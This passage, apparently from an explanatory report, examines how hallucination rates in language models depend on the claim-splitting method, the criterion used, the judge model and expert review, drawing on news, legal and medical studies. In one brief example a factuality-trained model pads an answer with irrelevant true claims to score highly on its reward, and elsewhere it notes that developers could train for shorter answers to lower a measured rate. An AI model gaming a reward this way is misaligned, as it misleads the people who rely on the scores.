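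| Wanner and colleagues' own prompt (fine) | 43.5 | 33.0% | 51.1% |
| PredPatt (grammatical parsing) | 33.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% |

Splitting text into more claims does not reliably raise or lower the score, since the coarsest and finest set-ups have the same average. PredPatt, which splits sentences by their grammar, accounts for most of the spread in scores. It produced claims such as "Rights are civil", and only 86% of its claims followed from the original sentence. It also moved GPT-4 from first to third among the 12 models.

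Without PredPatt, the average scores fall in a reassuringly narrow range, from 33.0% to 35.3%. GPT-4's scores, however, still range from 51.1% to 56.1%, and that five-point spread is wider than its lead over ChatGPT in any of the six remaining set-ups. If one lab scored GPT-4 with the fine prompt and another scored ChatGPT with FActScore's own prompt, ChatGPT would appear to be ahead, by 52.2% to 51.1%.

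Repetition also distorts the score. *Core* (2024) points out that a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by writing "Biden is a human" ten times. The paper proposes counting only claims that are informative and different from one another. The effect is much smaller on ordinary text. In *DnDScore* (2024), removing duplicates changed FActScore results by no more than two points for most splitting methods and by almost four for one.

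Outright mistakes in splitting answers into claims seem uncommon. Two reviewers checked 410 claims for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) and found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 splits. Correcting them by hand changed the scores by an average of 0.006 over all 120. The larger uncertainty comes from choices that careful evaluators can make differently, such as how much detail to keep in one claim.

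Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to avoid that choice in *TriQua*. Their example is the claim that, as of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. VeriScore keeps this as one claim, so the whole claim would fail if the year were wrong. Splitting it completely would separate the population figure from the conditions under which it is true. TriQua checks the parts together but scores them separately, as one main statement and two qualifiers, so if the year is wrong, only one of the three units fails. It also counts repeated units only once.

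Liu and colleagues compared the methods with human scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies, using five recent models as judges. TriQua came closest to the human scores with every judge, but its advantage over VeriScore was always less than one percentage point. Its score for a biography was off by about eight points on average. The human scores came from the original FActScore study and were based on its atomic facts, so the comparison favours methods that split text the way FActScore does.

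## How much the definition changes the rate

The 1,000 invented claims in the first section had a hallucination rate of 12% under source support and 2% under factual correctness. Measuring the gap in practice requires applying both criteria to the same real answers, but most published evaluations use only one. The share of papers that define hallucination has also fallen steadily since 2021, according to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026).

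In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on factual questions with short reference answers. Researchers often use such questions to test hallucination detectors. A model answers the questions, and a program labels each answer by comparing it with the reference, which may be a single word.

### The two criteria as formulas

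Let a be a model's answer, R the reference answers and c any claim in a. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, R ⊭ c that it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c that it contradicts the claim. In this notation, the two criteria are:

source support: S(a, R) = 1 if a contains a claim c with R ⊭ c, otherwise 0

factual correctness: F(a, R) = 1 if a contains a claim c with R ⊨ ¬c, or a claim c that is verifiable and not true, otherwise 0

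A value of 1 means the answer counts as a hallucination. A claim is "verifiable" here if it is specific, such as a name, date or number. A specific claim that the reviewer can neither confirm nor refute does not count as a hallucination under F, so F corresponds to the column of the invented table that counts only false claims.

One question asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". A model answered that it flows through Melbourne, the capital of the state of Victoria. The other three answers in the table are invented.

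| Answer | Source support | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | sound | sound |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | hallucination | sound |
| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | hallucination | hallucination |
| Sydney | hallucination | hallucination |

The two criteria give different verdicts only in the second row, where a correct answer includes a true addition. A correct reference never supports a false claim, so if all the verdicts and references are right, the source-support rate can't be lower than the factual rate. The difference between the two rates is the share of answers whose only fault is extra material that nobody has shown to be false.

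Both formulas are applied to whole answers, which widens the gap. In the invented example, each answer had ten claims. If the bad claims were distributed at random, about 72% of answers would contain at least one unsupported claim and about 18% at least one false claim. The gap between the two rates would grow from 10 percentage points when counting claims to 54 when counting answers.

### The same 900 answers under both criteria

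Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions in roughly equal parts from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They put each question to three small open models, Meta's Llama-3-8B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, starting from the reference and consulting Wikipedia or the web when the reference did not settle a claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed on 90.3% of those, with a kappa of 0.81.

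Seven language models then judged the same answers. Under the source-support prompt, they were to count any claim that the reference did not support, without using outside knowledge. Under the factual prompt, they were to work through a series of questions to reach a label, and not to treat a claim as contradicted just because the reference omitted it. Valjakka and colleagues reported each judge's bias, which is the hallucination rate it found minus the annotator's. The rates below, for four of the seven judges, are that bias plus the annotator's rate.

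| Who labelled, and by which criterion | Llama-3-8B's answers | Gemma-2-9B's answers | Mistral-7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator, factual | 44.7% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4, source support | 81.0% | 79.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4, factual | 47.0% | 37.7% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, source support | 67.0% | 57.3% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, factual | 42.7% | 34.7% | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, source support | 48.3% | 44.7% | 54.3% |
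| Claude Opus 4.7, factual | 44.3% | 35.7% | 52.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, source support | 52.3% | 59.0% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, factual | 20.7% | 22.3% | 12.7% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers under the source-support prompt, including 144 of the 147 that the annotator had passed, but only 176 under the factual prompt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 163 under the source-support prompt and 157 under the factual prompt. Both judges were among the most capable models available in early 2026, so capability alone does not explain the size of the shift.

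GPT-5.4 may have flagged more answers than Claude under the first prompt because Claude let true additions through despite the instruction. Most of these answers ran to several sentences and most of the references were very short, so a judge that took the instruction literally should have flagged nearly all of them. Nobody labelled the answers by hand for source support, so it is unclear which judge applied the prompt more accurately, and Valjakka and colleagues leave the cause open. The extra flags are errors only if the evaluator wanted to measure factual correctness; if the aim was to measure source support, Claude's 54.3% might be far too low.

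The three stronger judges in the table ranked the answering models in the same order as the annotator under either prompt, with Gemma-2-9B best and Mistral-7B worst, but the gaps between the models differed. The annotator's rates for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B were 6.7 points apart, compared with 1.7 points for GPT-5.4's source-support rates.

A weak judge was still inaccurate when its prompt named the right criterion. With the factual prompt, Llama-3-8B missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral-7B's answers and made the worst of the three models look the best. It had passed a check on six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition, but it did not apply the rule reliably to realistic answers.

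As with FActScore's automated judge, opposite errors can cancel out. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 16 of Gemma-2-9B's 300 answers and wrongly passed 17, so the factual rate it gave was within half a percentage point of the annotator's.

Older labelling programs differed even more from one another. A classifier that estimates whether the answer follows from the reference flagged 95% to 96% of each model's answers. ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap in wording between two texts, gave rates of 28% to 31%, well below the annotator's, even though Valjakka and colleagues had tuned its cut-off to agree with the annotator as well as possible. The tuned cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, whereas several earlier tests of hallucination detectors had used 0.3 or 0.5. Those tests may have used shorter answers, but a cut-off that suits one-line answers will flag a good paragraph because of its length.

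### Criterion or wording

The two prompts differ in more than their criterion. The factual prompt is longer and includes a decision tree, and either difference might explain why judges agreed better with the annotator when using it. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a structured source-support prompt and a short factual one, and ran all four combinations on the 900 answers with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The error counts work out at these rates, against 44.6% for the annotator:

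| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Source support | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| Factual correctness | 43.8% | 44.1% |

The criterion accounts for nearly all of the difference. Switching between factual correctness and source support changed the label on 30% of answers with the short prompts and 34% with the structured ones. Switching between short and structured prompts changed 4% of labels under factual correctness and 10% under source support, where the decision tree made the judge stricter. The short factual prompt used only one sentence to tell the judge that true information missing from the reference is not a hallucination. This control used a single judge, and Claude's small shift suggests that the effect would have been weaker with Claude as the judge.

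### Removing the additions

If true additions cause the extra flags, removing the additions should make the flags disappear. Valjakka and colleagues took the 140 answers that both annotators had passed and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut each one down to its core answer by deleting words, without rewriting any. People who did not know the judge's labels checked whether each core answer was still intact and rejected two cases. The average length of the remaining 138 answers fell from 48 words to 16.

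GPT-5-mini then judged both versions under the source-support prompt. It flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). The deletions cleared 45 answers and caused four new flags.

So additions explain more than half of the false positives in this sample. Some of the 32 may still have contained extra material, because the people checking the deletions had to confirm only that the core answer was intact. Some additions were not factual claims. Ten randomly chosen examples included an AI's remarks about having no personal opinions and advice on training an old dog. A short reference doesn't support such additions, and a single label for the whole answer doesn't show whether the unsupported part is a pleasantry or an invented date.

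The result also suggests that a developer could easily game the measure on open questions by training a model to give shorter answers, which could lower its source-support rate without making it more accurate.

### How far the result carries

The three models that answered the questions are small and date from 2024. A stronger model would probably make fewer false claims but wouldn't necessarily add less background, so the ratio between its two rates could be larger. Longer references would support more of what a model adds and bring the rates closer together. All the questions were in English. The overall rate also depends on the mix of question sets, since the annotator failed 72% of the HotpotQA answers and about 30% of the answers in the other sets.

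A single annotator's labels served as the ground truth in every comparison, and nobody adjudicated the disagreements with the second annotator. The annotators also did not record how often they had to look beyond the reference.

The judges also disagreed with the labels more often on longer answers. An output limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers, and the annotators labelled them as they stood. With the factual prompt, the three judges closest to the annotator disagreed with the labels on only 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. These verdicts are therefore least secure for the long answers that people now expect from chatbots.

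### Relevance, evidence and the choice of judge

Long answers require further choices, which can affect the rate just as much. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retested five methods of training models to be more factual, including FactAlign. They applied each method to the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared the results with the untrained model. They scored long answers with VeriScore and short ones with a language model that compared each answer with a reference. They also varied the evaluation while keeping the answers fixed. The table shows how this affected the untrained model's results.

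| Change to the evaluation | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant claims earn no credit | Precision, biographies | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| Irrelevant claims earn no credit | Precision, other factual requests | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| Subject's Wikipedia article replaces web search | Precision, biographies | 35.1% | 14.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b replaces GPT-4o as judge | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | 41.6% | 46.6% |

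VeriScore credits any claim that the search results support, whether or not it answers the question. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one of the trained models wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. Web sources support these general claims about garden design, and the answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factual-precision part of the training reward.

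Amatya and colleagues had a language model mark each claim as relevant or irrelevant. When irrelevant claims received no credit, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on other factual requests, for every version of the tested model that answered at length. Based on the published averages, the irrelevant claims appear to have stayed in the denominator. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, 12 of them supported, and two of those 12 are irrelevant. Its precision falls from 60% to 50% if the two stay in the denominator, but only to 56% if they are removed.

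Subtracting this filtered precision from 100% may not give a hallucination rate, because the result can include claims that are true but irrelevant. A true remark about soil is irrelevant, but it isn't a hallucination under either criterion. The filter was also unreliable. Where two human reviewers agreed, they confirmed 99% of its "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones, so Amatya and colleagues treat the drops as upper limits.

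Changing the evidence had a larger effect. For the same biographies and extracted claims, the share of unsupported claims rose from 65% with web search to 86% with the subject's Wikipedia article. A gap of this size is compatible with the close correlations between Google and Wikipedia counts in the FactAlign paper. However, Amatya and colleagues searched only the subject's own article, so they would have missed some supporting facts on other pages.

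Changing the source of evidence left the ranking of models the same in one test but not in another. Under SAFE's procedure, the released FactAlign model beat its starting model by 2.7 points with web search and by 3.1 with a Wikipedia index. On the biographies, two of the trained models ranked below the untrained model with web search but above it with the subject's article.

Scoring conventions also had large effects. The FAITH method shortened most answers to about a word, and many contained no claims. On the non-biographical requests, its VeriScore precision was 10.1% when answers with no claims scored zero and 78.1% when those answers were excluded. The combined score depends on K, the number of supported claims needed for full marks on length. For the untrained model's biographies, the score was 44.2% with K set to 5 and 33.1% with K set to 29.

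Amatya and colleagues conclude that the evidence source, the value of K and the judge each changed the scores more than any training method did. This is true of the improvements but not the losses. The only significant improvements were higher precision for FAITH's near-empty biographies and a 1.7-point gain in the combined score for biographies after the relevance filter. FAITH and another method, FactGRPO, lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 25 and 18 points respectively. Those drops remained under both judges, although changing the judge altered up to a third of the individual labels. The short-question figures also depend on how often each model refused to answer.

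### How many "unsupported" verdicts hold up

Two members of the team checked 300 of VeriScore's claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. They chose equal numbers from each version of the model and balanced the sample across the automatic labels. For each claim, they saw up to ten search results and decided whether these supported it. If the results were inconclusive, they counted the claim as unsupported, as VeriScore does.

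The reviewers gave the same verdict on 203 of the 261 claims that both had labelled for web support. Within those 203, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. Suppose an evaluator reports that 30% of a model's claims are unsupported. If the audit's figures carry over, the corrected rate is:

0.30 × 0.65 + 0.70 × 0.03 = 0.195 + 0.021 ≈ 22%

So more than a quarter of the reported rate would come from VeriScore's errors. This calculation assumes that the reviewers were right whenever they agreed, and that VeriScore did equally well on the 58 claims they disagreed about. The second assumption is doubtful because those claims were probably harder. The calculation also assumes that the 65% and 97% hold for a different model and a different mix of claims. The audited biographies had far more than 30% unsupported claims, and flags are more often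 wrong when unsupported claims are rarer, so the true rate for such a model could be below 22%.

The corrected figure is still a rate of unsupported claims, not false ones, because the reviewers used only the search results they were shown. This kind of correction can't turn a source-support rate into a factual one unless someone also checks whether the claims are true.

### Which tasks call for which criterion

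*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that an output can meaningfully be called a hallucination only once the evaluator has specified three things: the "reference world" (the facts used to judge the output), what the model could see, and what takes priority when sources conflict. For an open question, the reference world is the real world, and a model with no documents has only what it learned in training.

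That fits the advice from Valjakka and colleagues, who don't regard source support as a mistaken criterion in general. It is often the right one for summaries, such as that of the discharge letter, and for systems that answer from retrieved documents, such as one that tells a lawyer what a contract provides. Factual correctness is the better criterion for a question such as which city the Yarra flows through, because the one-word reference was meant only for marking the answer, not as a full account of what a model may truthfully add.

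Many products need answers that are both faithful to their sources and factually correct. For example, a medical assistant that answers from a hospital's guidelines should not attribute its own advice to the guidelines or repeat a guideline that is out of date. A single criterion would miss one of these faults. Labelling each claim twice, once against the guidelines and once against current medical evidence, would catch both, but the second check needs a reviewer who knows the medicine.

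## The case for relying on expert and external reviewers

Some evaluators want subject experts to check answers in every field, not just medicine. They think the best available verdicts come from professionals who don't work for the developer, such as journalists for news or lawyers for legal research.

Reviewers who know a subject can notice mistakes that look like sound statements. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated AI assistants' answers to news questions. In one answer collected by Czech Radio, the search assistant Perplexity claimed that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither bans nor expressly permits it.

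Professionals may also have better evidence. When Google's Gemini quoted a comedy segment from Radio France, the broadcaster could compare the quotation with its own transcript and see that Gemini had added words. An automated judge that reads only search snippets would probably have missed this. But professionals sometimes lack the evidence they need. The Swiss broadcaster SRF found it "nearly impossible" to verify ChatGPT's answer about Chinese exports, because many of the numbers were in neither of the cited sources.

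External review also makes a hallucination rate easier to trust. A developer that grades its own model benefits from a low rate, and it also chooses the questions and the definition of a hallucination. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an October 2026 report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, argues that AI companies should not grade their own work. Outside reviewers can also publish their records for others to inspect. Full Fact's appendix sets out its questions, benchmark answers and analysis, so readers can dispute specific verdicts.

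### From guidelines to a final verdict

Two good journalists may disagree about whether a missing caveat is a serious fault, so evaluators start with written guidelines that define each label and give borderline examples. Many also write a benchmark answer to each question, preferably before they see any model's answer. Benchmark answers on current affairs need a date. The EBU and BBC told their journalists to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so that later events would not make a correct answer look wrong.

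In a full double review, two people label every answer without seeing each other's verdicts. A senior reviewer or a panel then resolves any disagreements, usually after reading both reviewers' reasons.

It is cheaper to recheck only the answers that the first reviewer flagged. This improves the individual verdicts but can make the reported rate less accurate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are faulty, and first reviewers flag 160 of them along with 40 sound ones. They report a rate of 20%, which is correct because the 40 false alarms offset the 40 faulty answers they missed. If a second reviewer then clears 30 of the false alarms, the reported rate falls to 17%, because nobody has rechecked the unflagged answers for missed faults.

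In *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, experts scored each paragraph from 1 to 5 for factuality. To turn such scores into a hallucination rate, an evaluator has to choose the score below which a paragraph fails.

### News answers in 22 newsrooms

In the EBU and BBC study, broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The study covered 18 countries and 14 languages, and 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

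The journalists rated every answer for accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context. For each criterion, they could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An accuracy issue was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Project teams at each broadcaster then checked that every significant issue had clear evidence and the right classification, consulting the original journalist where necessary, and a central team checked again. The published method describes no equivalent check for accuracy issues in answers that the original journalist had passed.

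The table shows the results under four ways of counting. The two accuracy rows come from the study's raw counts and leave out the separate question about direct quotations.

| What counts as a fault | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant accuracy issue | 18% | 20% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| Significant sourcing issue | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 31% |
| At least one significant issue of any kind | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% | 45% |
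| Any accuracy issue, minor or significant | 45% | 51% | 46% | 50% | 48% |

Gemini has by far the most answers with a significant issue but the fewest with a significant factual inaccuracy. When misquotations are counted too, Gemini no longer has the fewest. The rates for all four assistants are then between 18% and 22%, and the overall rate is 20%.

Most of Gemini's faults concerned sources. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, which counted as a significant sourcing issue. In 54%, it made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources, often by crediting the broadcaster without linking to it. The EBU and BBC suggest that the request to use the broadcaster's sources may have prompted this behaviour. If so, Gemini might have fewer sourcing issues when people ask the same questions without naming a broadcaster.

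None of these figures is exactly a hallucination rate. The sourcing figure comes closest to measuring source support, but it includes answers whose only fault may be a missing link. The accuracy figures come closest to measuring factual correctness, but they count outdated facts as errors, including three answers that still named Francis as pope after his death. Those answers are false, but under Bang and colleagues' definition, repeating outdated training data would not make them hallucinations. The study also rated whole answers, so it can't show what share of the assistants' claims was wrong.

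The rate of significant issues also depended on which questions were asked. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of the answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The reviewers were independent of the AI companies, but their employers had interests of their own. Public broadcasters want more control over how assistants use their journalism and more prominent links to it, and the report includes both demands. CBC/Radio-Canada, whose journalists took part, is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Hiding the assistants' names reduces the risk that reviewers favour one company over another, but it doesn't remove a shared incentive to judge all of them severely. This incentive matters more for judgments about sourcing, where the broadcasters'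 reputations are at stake, than for factual questions such as whether Francis was still pope.

Only the BBC had taken part in an earlier round. Between December 2024 and the 2025 study, the share of assistant answers in its sample with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. The share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%. Treating the answers as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 22 percentage points for the overall drop. The interval for accuracy issues runs from a 1-point rise to a 13-point drop, so accuracy may not have improved. The questions also changed between the rounds, and the BBC switched from mostly paid versions of the assistants to free ones.

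Human review is slow enough that products change before the results appear. When the study came out in October 2025, ChatGPT's free version had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures, which suggests that no later round had appeared. The figures are for the free products of mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to current ones.

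### How 45% became an error rate

The confusion about the 45% began with the BBC's own announcement, which DrWebDomain's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* (2025) reposted. The announcement's headline claimed that assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time, and The Sofia Globe's *Study* repeated the claim in its headline. But the 45% includes answers that report the news correctly and omit a link, which is not misrepresentation.

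Journalism.co.uk went a little further with the headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, although the article itself gave the separate figures correctly. *AI Assistants Threaten News Integrity and Public Trust, Major Study Finds* (Tsimitakis, 2025) reported that 45% of answers had "accuracy issues" and that 20% were "completely unreliable". In fact, 45% had a significant issue of some kind, and 20% had a significant accuracy issue.

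The EBU (2025) press release lists "hallucinated details" alongside outdated information as part of the 20%, so the hallucination rate in this narrower sense is below 20%. The headline findings do not give the exact rate. Someone who reads only the last version and uses "hallucination" for any AI error will take the rate to be 45%.

A similar gap appeared in a May 2026 report by the start-up Forum AI on how four chatbots handle the news. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, but only about 36% contained a factual error. A politically slanted answer with no false statement would count towards only the first figure.

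Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* calls its 12,542 responses "expert-judged", but The Straits Times reported that the company graded them with its own AI model, built with input from experts. The model's verdicts have the authority of expert review only to the extent that they match what the experts would have decided. After the results came out, an Anthropic spokesperson asked to review the underlying data.

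Press figures can also mislead when the prompts are unusual. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, announced that AI models "spread falsehoods in the news 35% of the time", up from 18% a year earlier. Its audit tests how chatbots handle claims already known to be false, so 35% is not a rate for ordinary news questions. Part of the rise also comes from chatbots answering more prompts. The EBU and BBC report cites NewsGuard's finding that the share of prompts without a response fell from 31% to zero over the same year. If the 18% and 31% are both shares of all prompts, the false share of answered prompts rose from about 26% (18 ÷ 69) to 35%.

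### Fact-checkers and the same 22 questions

Full Fact designed its benchmark to follow chatbots over time, asking them the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic subjects, such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, names the five chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek.

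Full Fact's staff annotated responses by hand under five criteria:

- factuality, which covers accurate claims, avoiding hallucination and representing the evidence correctly
- transparency about sources, uncertainty and limitations
- timeliness, or whether the information is current
- consistency between days and between ways of asking
- civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation.

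The charity Full Fact says in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* that it uses the same editorial standards as it does for claims by public figures.

The report's introduction describes the overall results as mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation surrounding the more sensitive questions. However, some presented old information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it.

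A knowledgeable reviewer can catch mistakes that a check of the arithmetic would miss. On 4 August, according to TRT Haber, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. The fact-checkers worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included arrivals on 1 August, when it should have stopped at the end of June.

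Repeating the questions exposed faults that a single test could miss. Several chatbots were asked when England last won a major football trophy. On some days they correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, and on others they answered 2022. A chatbot that is right on six days out of seven has an error rate of about 14% on that question, but a test on a single day can only show 0% or 100%.

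Repeating questions does not widen the range of subjects, though. Asking five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for 70 days would produce 7,700 answers, but still on only 22 questions. If a chatbot always fails two of them and always passes the rest, its rate is 9% on the first day and stays there for all ten weeks. The extra answers make that figure more precise for those 22 questions but reveal almost nothing about how the chatbot would do on others.

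The criteria also make comparison with the news study difficult. On 15 September, a DeepSeek response named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. The EBU and BBC counted such outdated information as an accuracy fault. Full Fact has a separate criterion for timeliness, so a rate based only on its factuality scores could miss some of these errors.

### Legal research tools

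Lawyers can often settle whether an answer is correct by reading the statute or judgment it relies on. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford University (2024) used this kind of review in *Hallucination-Free?* to test commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They wrote just over 200 legal questions, including some that rested on a false premise, and registered the study design in advance. They labelled each answer by hand for whether it was correct and whether its citations supported it.

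Under their definition, an answer is a hallucination if it is incorrect or if it cites a source that does not support its claims. Suppose a lawyer asks how long a client has to file an appeal, and the tool correctly answers 30 days. The answer is a hallucination if it cites a case about something else, but if it cites nothing, it is "incomplete", the same category as a refusal. The definition therefore combines factual correctness with source support, but source support is assessed only when the tool gives a citation.

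LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, compared with about 33% for Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and about 43% for the general-purpose GPT-4. Lexis+ AI was more useful than Ask Practical Law AI because it answered about 65% of questions accurately, while more than 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete. When incomplete answers are excluded, the hallucination rate rises to about 21% for Lexis+ AI and over 40% for Ask Practical Law AI.

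LexisNexis had advertised linked citations that were free of hallucinations. That claim could be true if it meant only that each link led to a real document, but the Stanford team also checked whether the document supported the answer. This is strong evidence for outside review, because the company and the researchers could reach opposite verdicts on the same answer without either making a factual mistake.

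The study also shows that outside reviewers depend on access to the tools they test. The team could not get the Westlaw tool at first, so it tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. Thomson Reuters objected that this was the wrong product for such questions, and the team added the Westlaw tool once the company provided access. The rates are for the tools as they were in 2024, on questions the researchers chose partly for their difficulty.

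### Court rulings without a denominator

A court's finding that a citation is fabricated is among the strongest verdicts available on an AI error. The judge can order the lawyers to produce the decision they cited, the other side has a reason to look for it, and the lawyers can defend themselves before the judge publishes a reasoned ruling. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York ordered lawyers to produce the decisions they had cited. They could not produce genuine copies of several because ChatGPT had invented them, and the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

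Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, collects rulings from around the world in a public database of cases in which a party relied on hallucinated material. The collection shows that the problem is real and recurs in many courts. It can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain fabricated citations, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without being caught. The number of rulings depends on three quantities:

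rulings = filings that used AI × share with fabricated citations × share of those that a court identifies

Suppose a database gained 500 rulings in a year. They could come from 10,000 AI-assisted filings, if 10% contained fabrications and courts identified half of those, or from a million filings, if 0.5% contained fabrications and courts identified a tenth. The fabrication rate in the first case is 20 times the rate in the second. A rising count also doesn't prove that models have become less reliable, since more lawyers may be using AI or more opponents may be checking citations.

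Even a complete count of filings would not give the model's hallucination rate, because careful lawyers remove invented cases before they file, while others may submit several from one conversation. Similarly, Full Fact reported "dozens of major errors" from an earlier trial of chatbots. Each error may be well documented, but calculating a rate requires the number of answers the fact-checkers examined.

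## Whether reviewers find the errors and agree on them

The case for expert review assumes that reviewers notice most of the errors in an answer, and that others with the same training would give the same verdicts. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, tested both assumptions on chatbots' answers to medical questions. Their first-pass reviewers found only about a fifth of the errors that later reviewers confirmed, and the later reviewers often disagreed with one another.

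### Medical answers reviewed twice

The study covers 541 answers to questions a patient or parent might ask about cystic fibrosis or children's infectious diseases. Two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, wrote 401 of them. GPT-4.1 wrote the other 140 under a prompt designed to insert a factual error, so the share of faulty answers doesn't show how often chatbots make mistakes in ordinary use.

A program split each answer into passages at its line breaks. The 20 first-pass reviewers were eight medical professionals, six students in medical training and six AI researchers. At least two people reviewed 1,741 of the 2,161 passages that contained claims. Reviewers disagreed about 402 of these, unanimously passed 1,333 and unanimously failed only six.

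OpenAI's GPT-5 then served as an automated judge. It was told in its prompt that errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one. It still flagged 389 passages that no reviewer had flagged.

Cecil and Freedman sent 834 passages to adjudication. These were the 402 disputed passages, the 389 that only the judge had flagged, eight that only people had flagged, and 35 in which GPT-4.1 should have inserted an error but nobody had found one. At least one medical expert and one fact-checker adjudicated each passage. The 21 medical experts were general practitioners who answered from their own knowledge. The 156 fact-checkers had passed a skills test on Prolific, a recruitment platform, and had to look for a trusted source. Both groups saw the earlier comments on the passage, but not whether a person or the judge had written them.

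Medical experts confirmed an error in 692 of the 834 passages, and fact-checkers in 596. If the passages outside the pool keep their first-pass verdicts, about 32% of all passages with claims contain an error according to the medical experts, and about 28% according to the fact-checkers. Going by the published agreement counts, the average first-pass reviewer flagged about 8%, so an evaluator who stopped after one review would have reported roughly a quarter of the adjudicated rate.

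The next table gives the sensitivity and precision of each set of labels, where precision is the share of a set's flags that the trusted labels confirm. The adjudicated labels combine the adjudicators' verdicts with the first-pass verdicts that nobody disputed.

| Labels tested | Trusted labels | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single first-pass reviewer | Adjudicated by medical experts | 87% | 21% |
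| A single first-pass reviewer | Adjudicated by fact-checkers | 75% | 20% |
| GPT-5 judge | Adjudicated by medical experts | 90% | 71% |
| GPT-5 judge | Adjudicated by fact-checkers | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5 judge | Unanimous first-pass labels only | 2% | 83% |

Every row uses the judge's flags from the same run. The unanimous first-pass labels include only six errors, and the judge found five of them. Nearly all its other flags on those passages counted as false alarms. Adjudicators later confirmed most of those flags, so an evaluator with only the first-pass labels would have greatly underrated the judge.

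But the judge can't simply replace the reviewers, since it missed 20% to 29% of the adjudicated errors, including some that people had caught.

Medical training did not help the first-pass reviewers find errors. Of the errors identified in the medical experts' adjudication, the medical professionals caught 12%, the students 22% and the AI researchers 37%. The groups reviewed different passages, so the comparison is rough. One likely reason is that students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, whereas the professionals could rely on memory.

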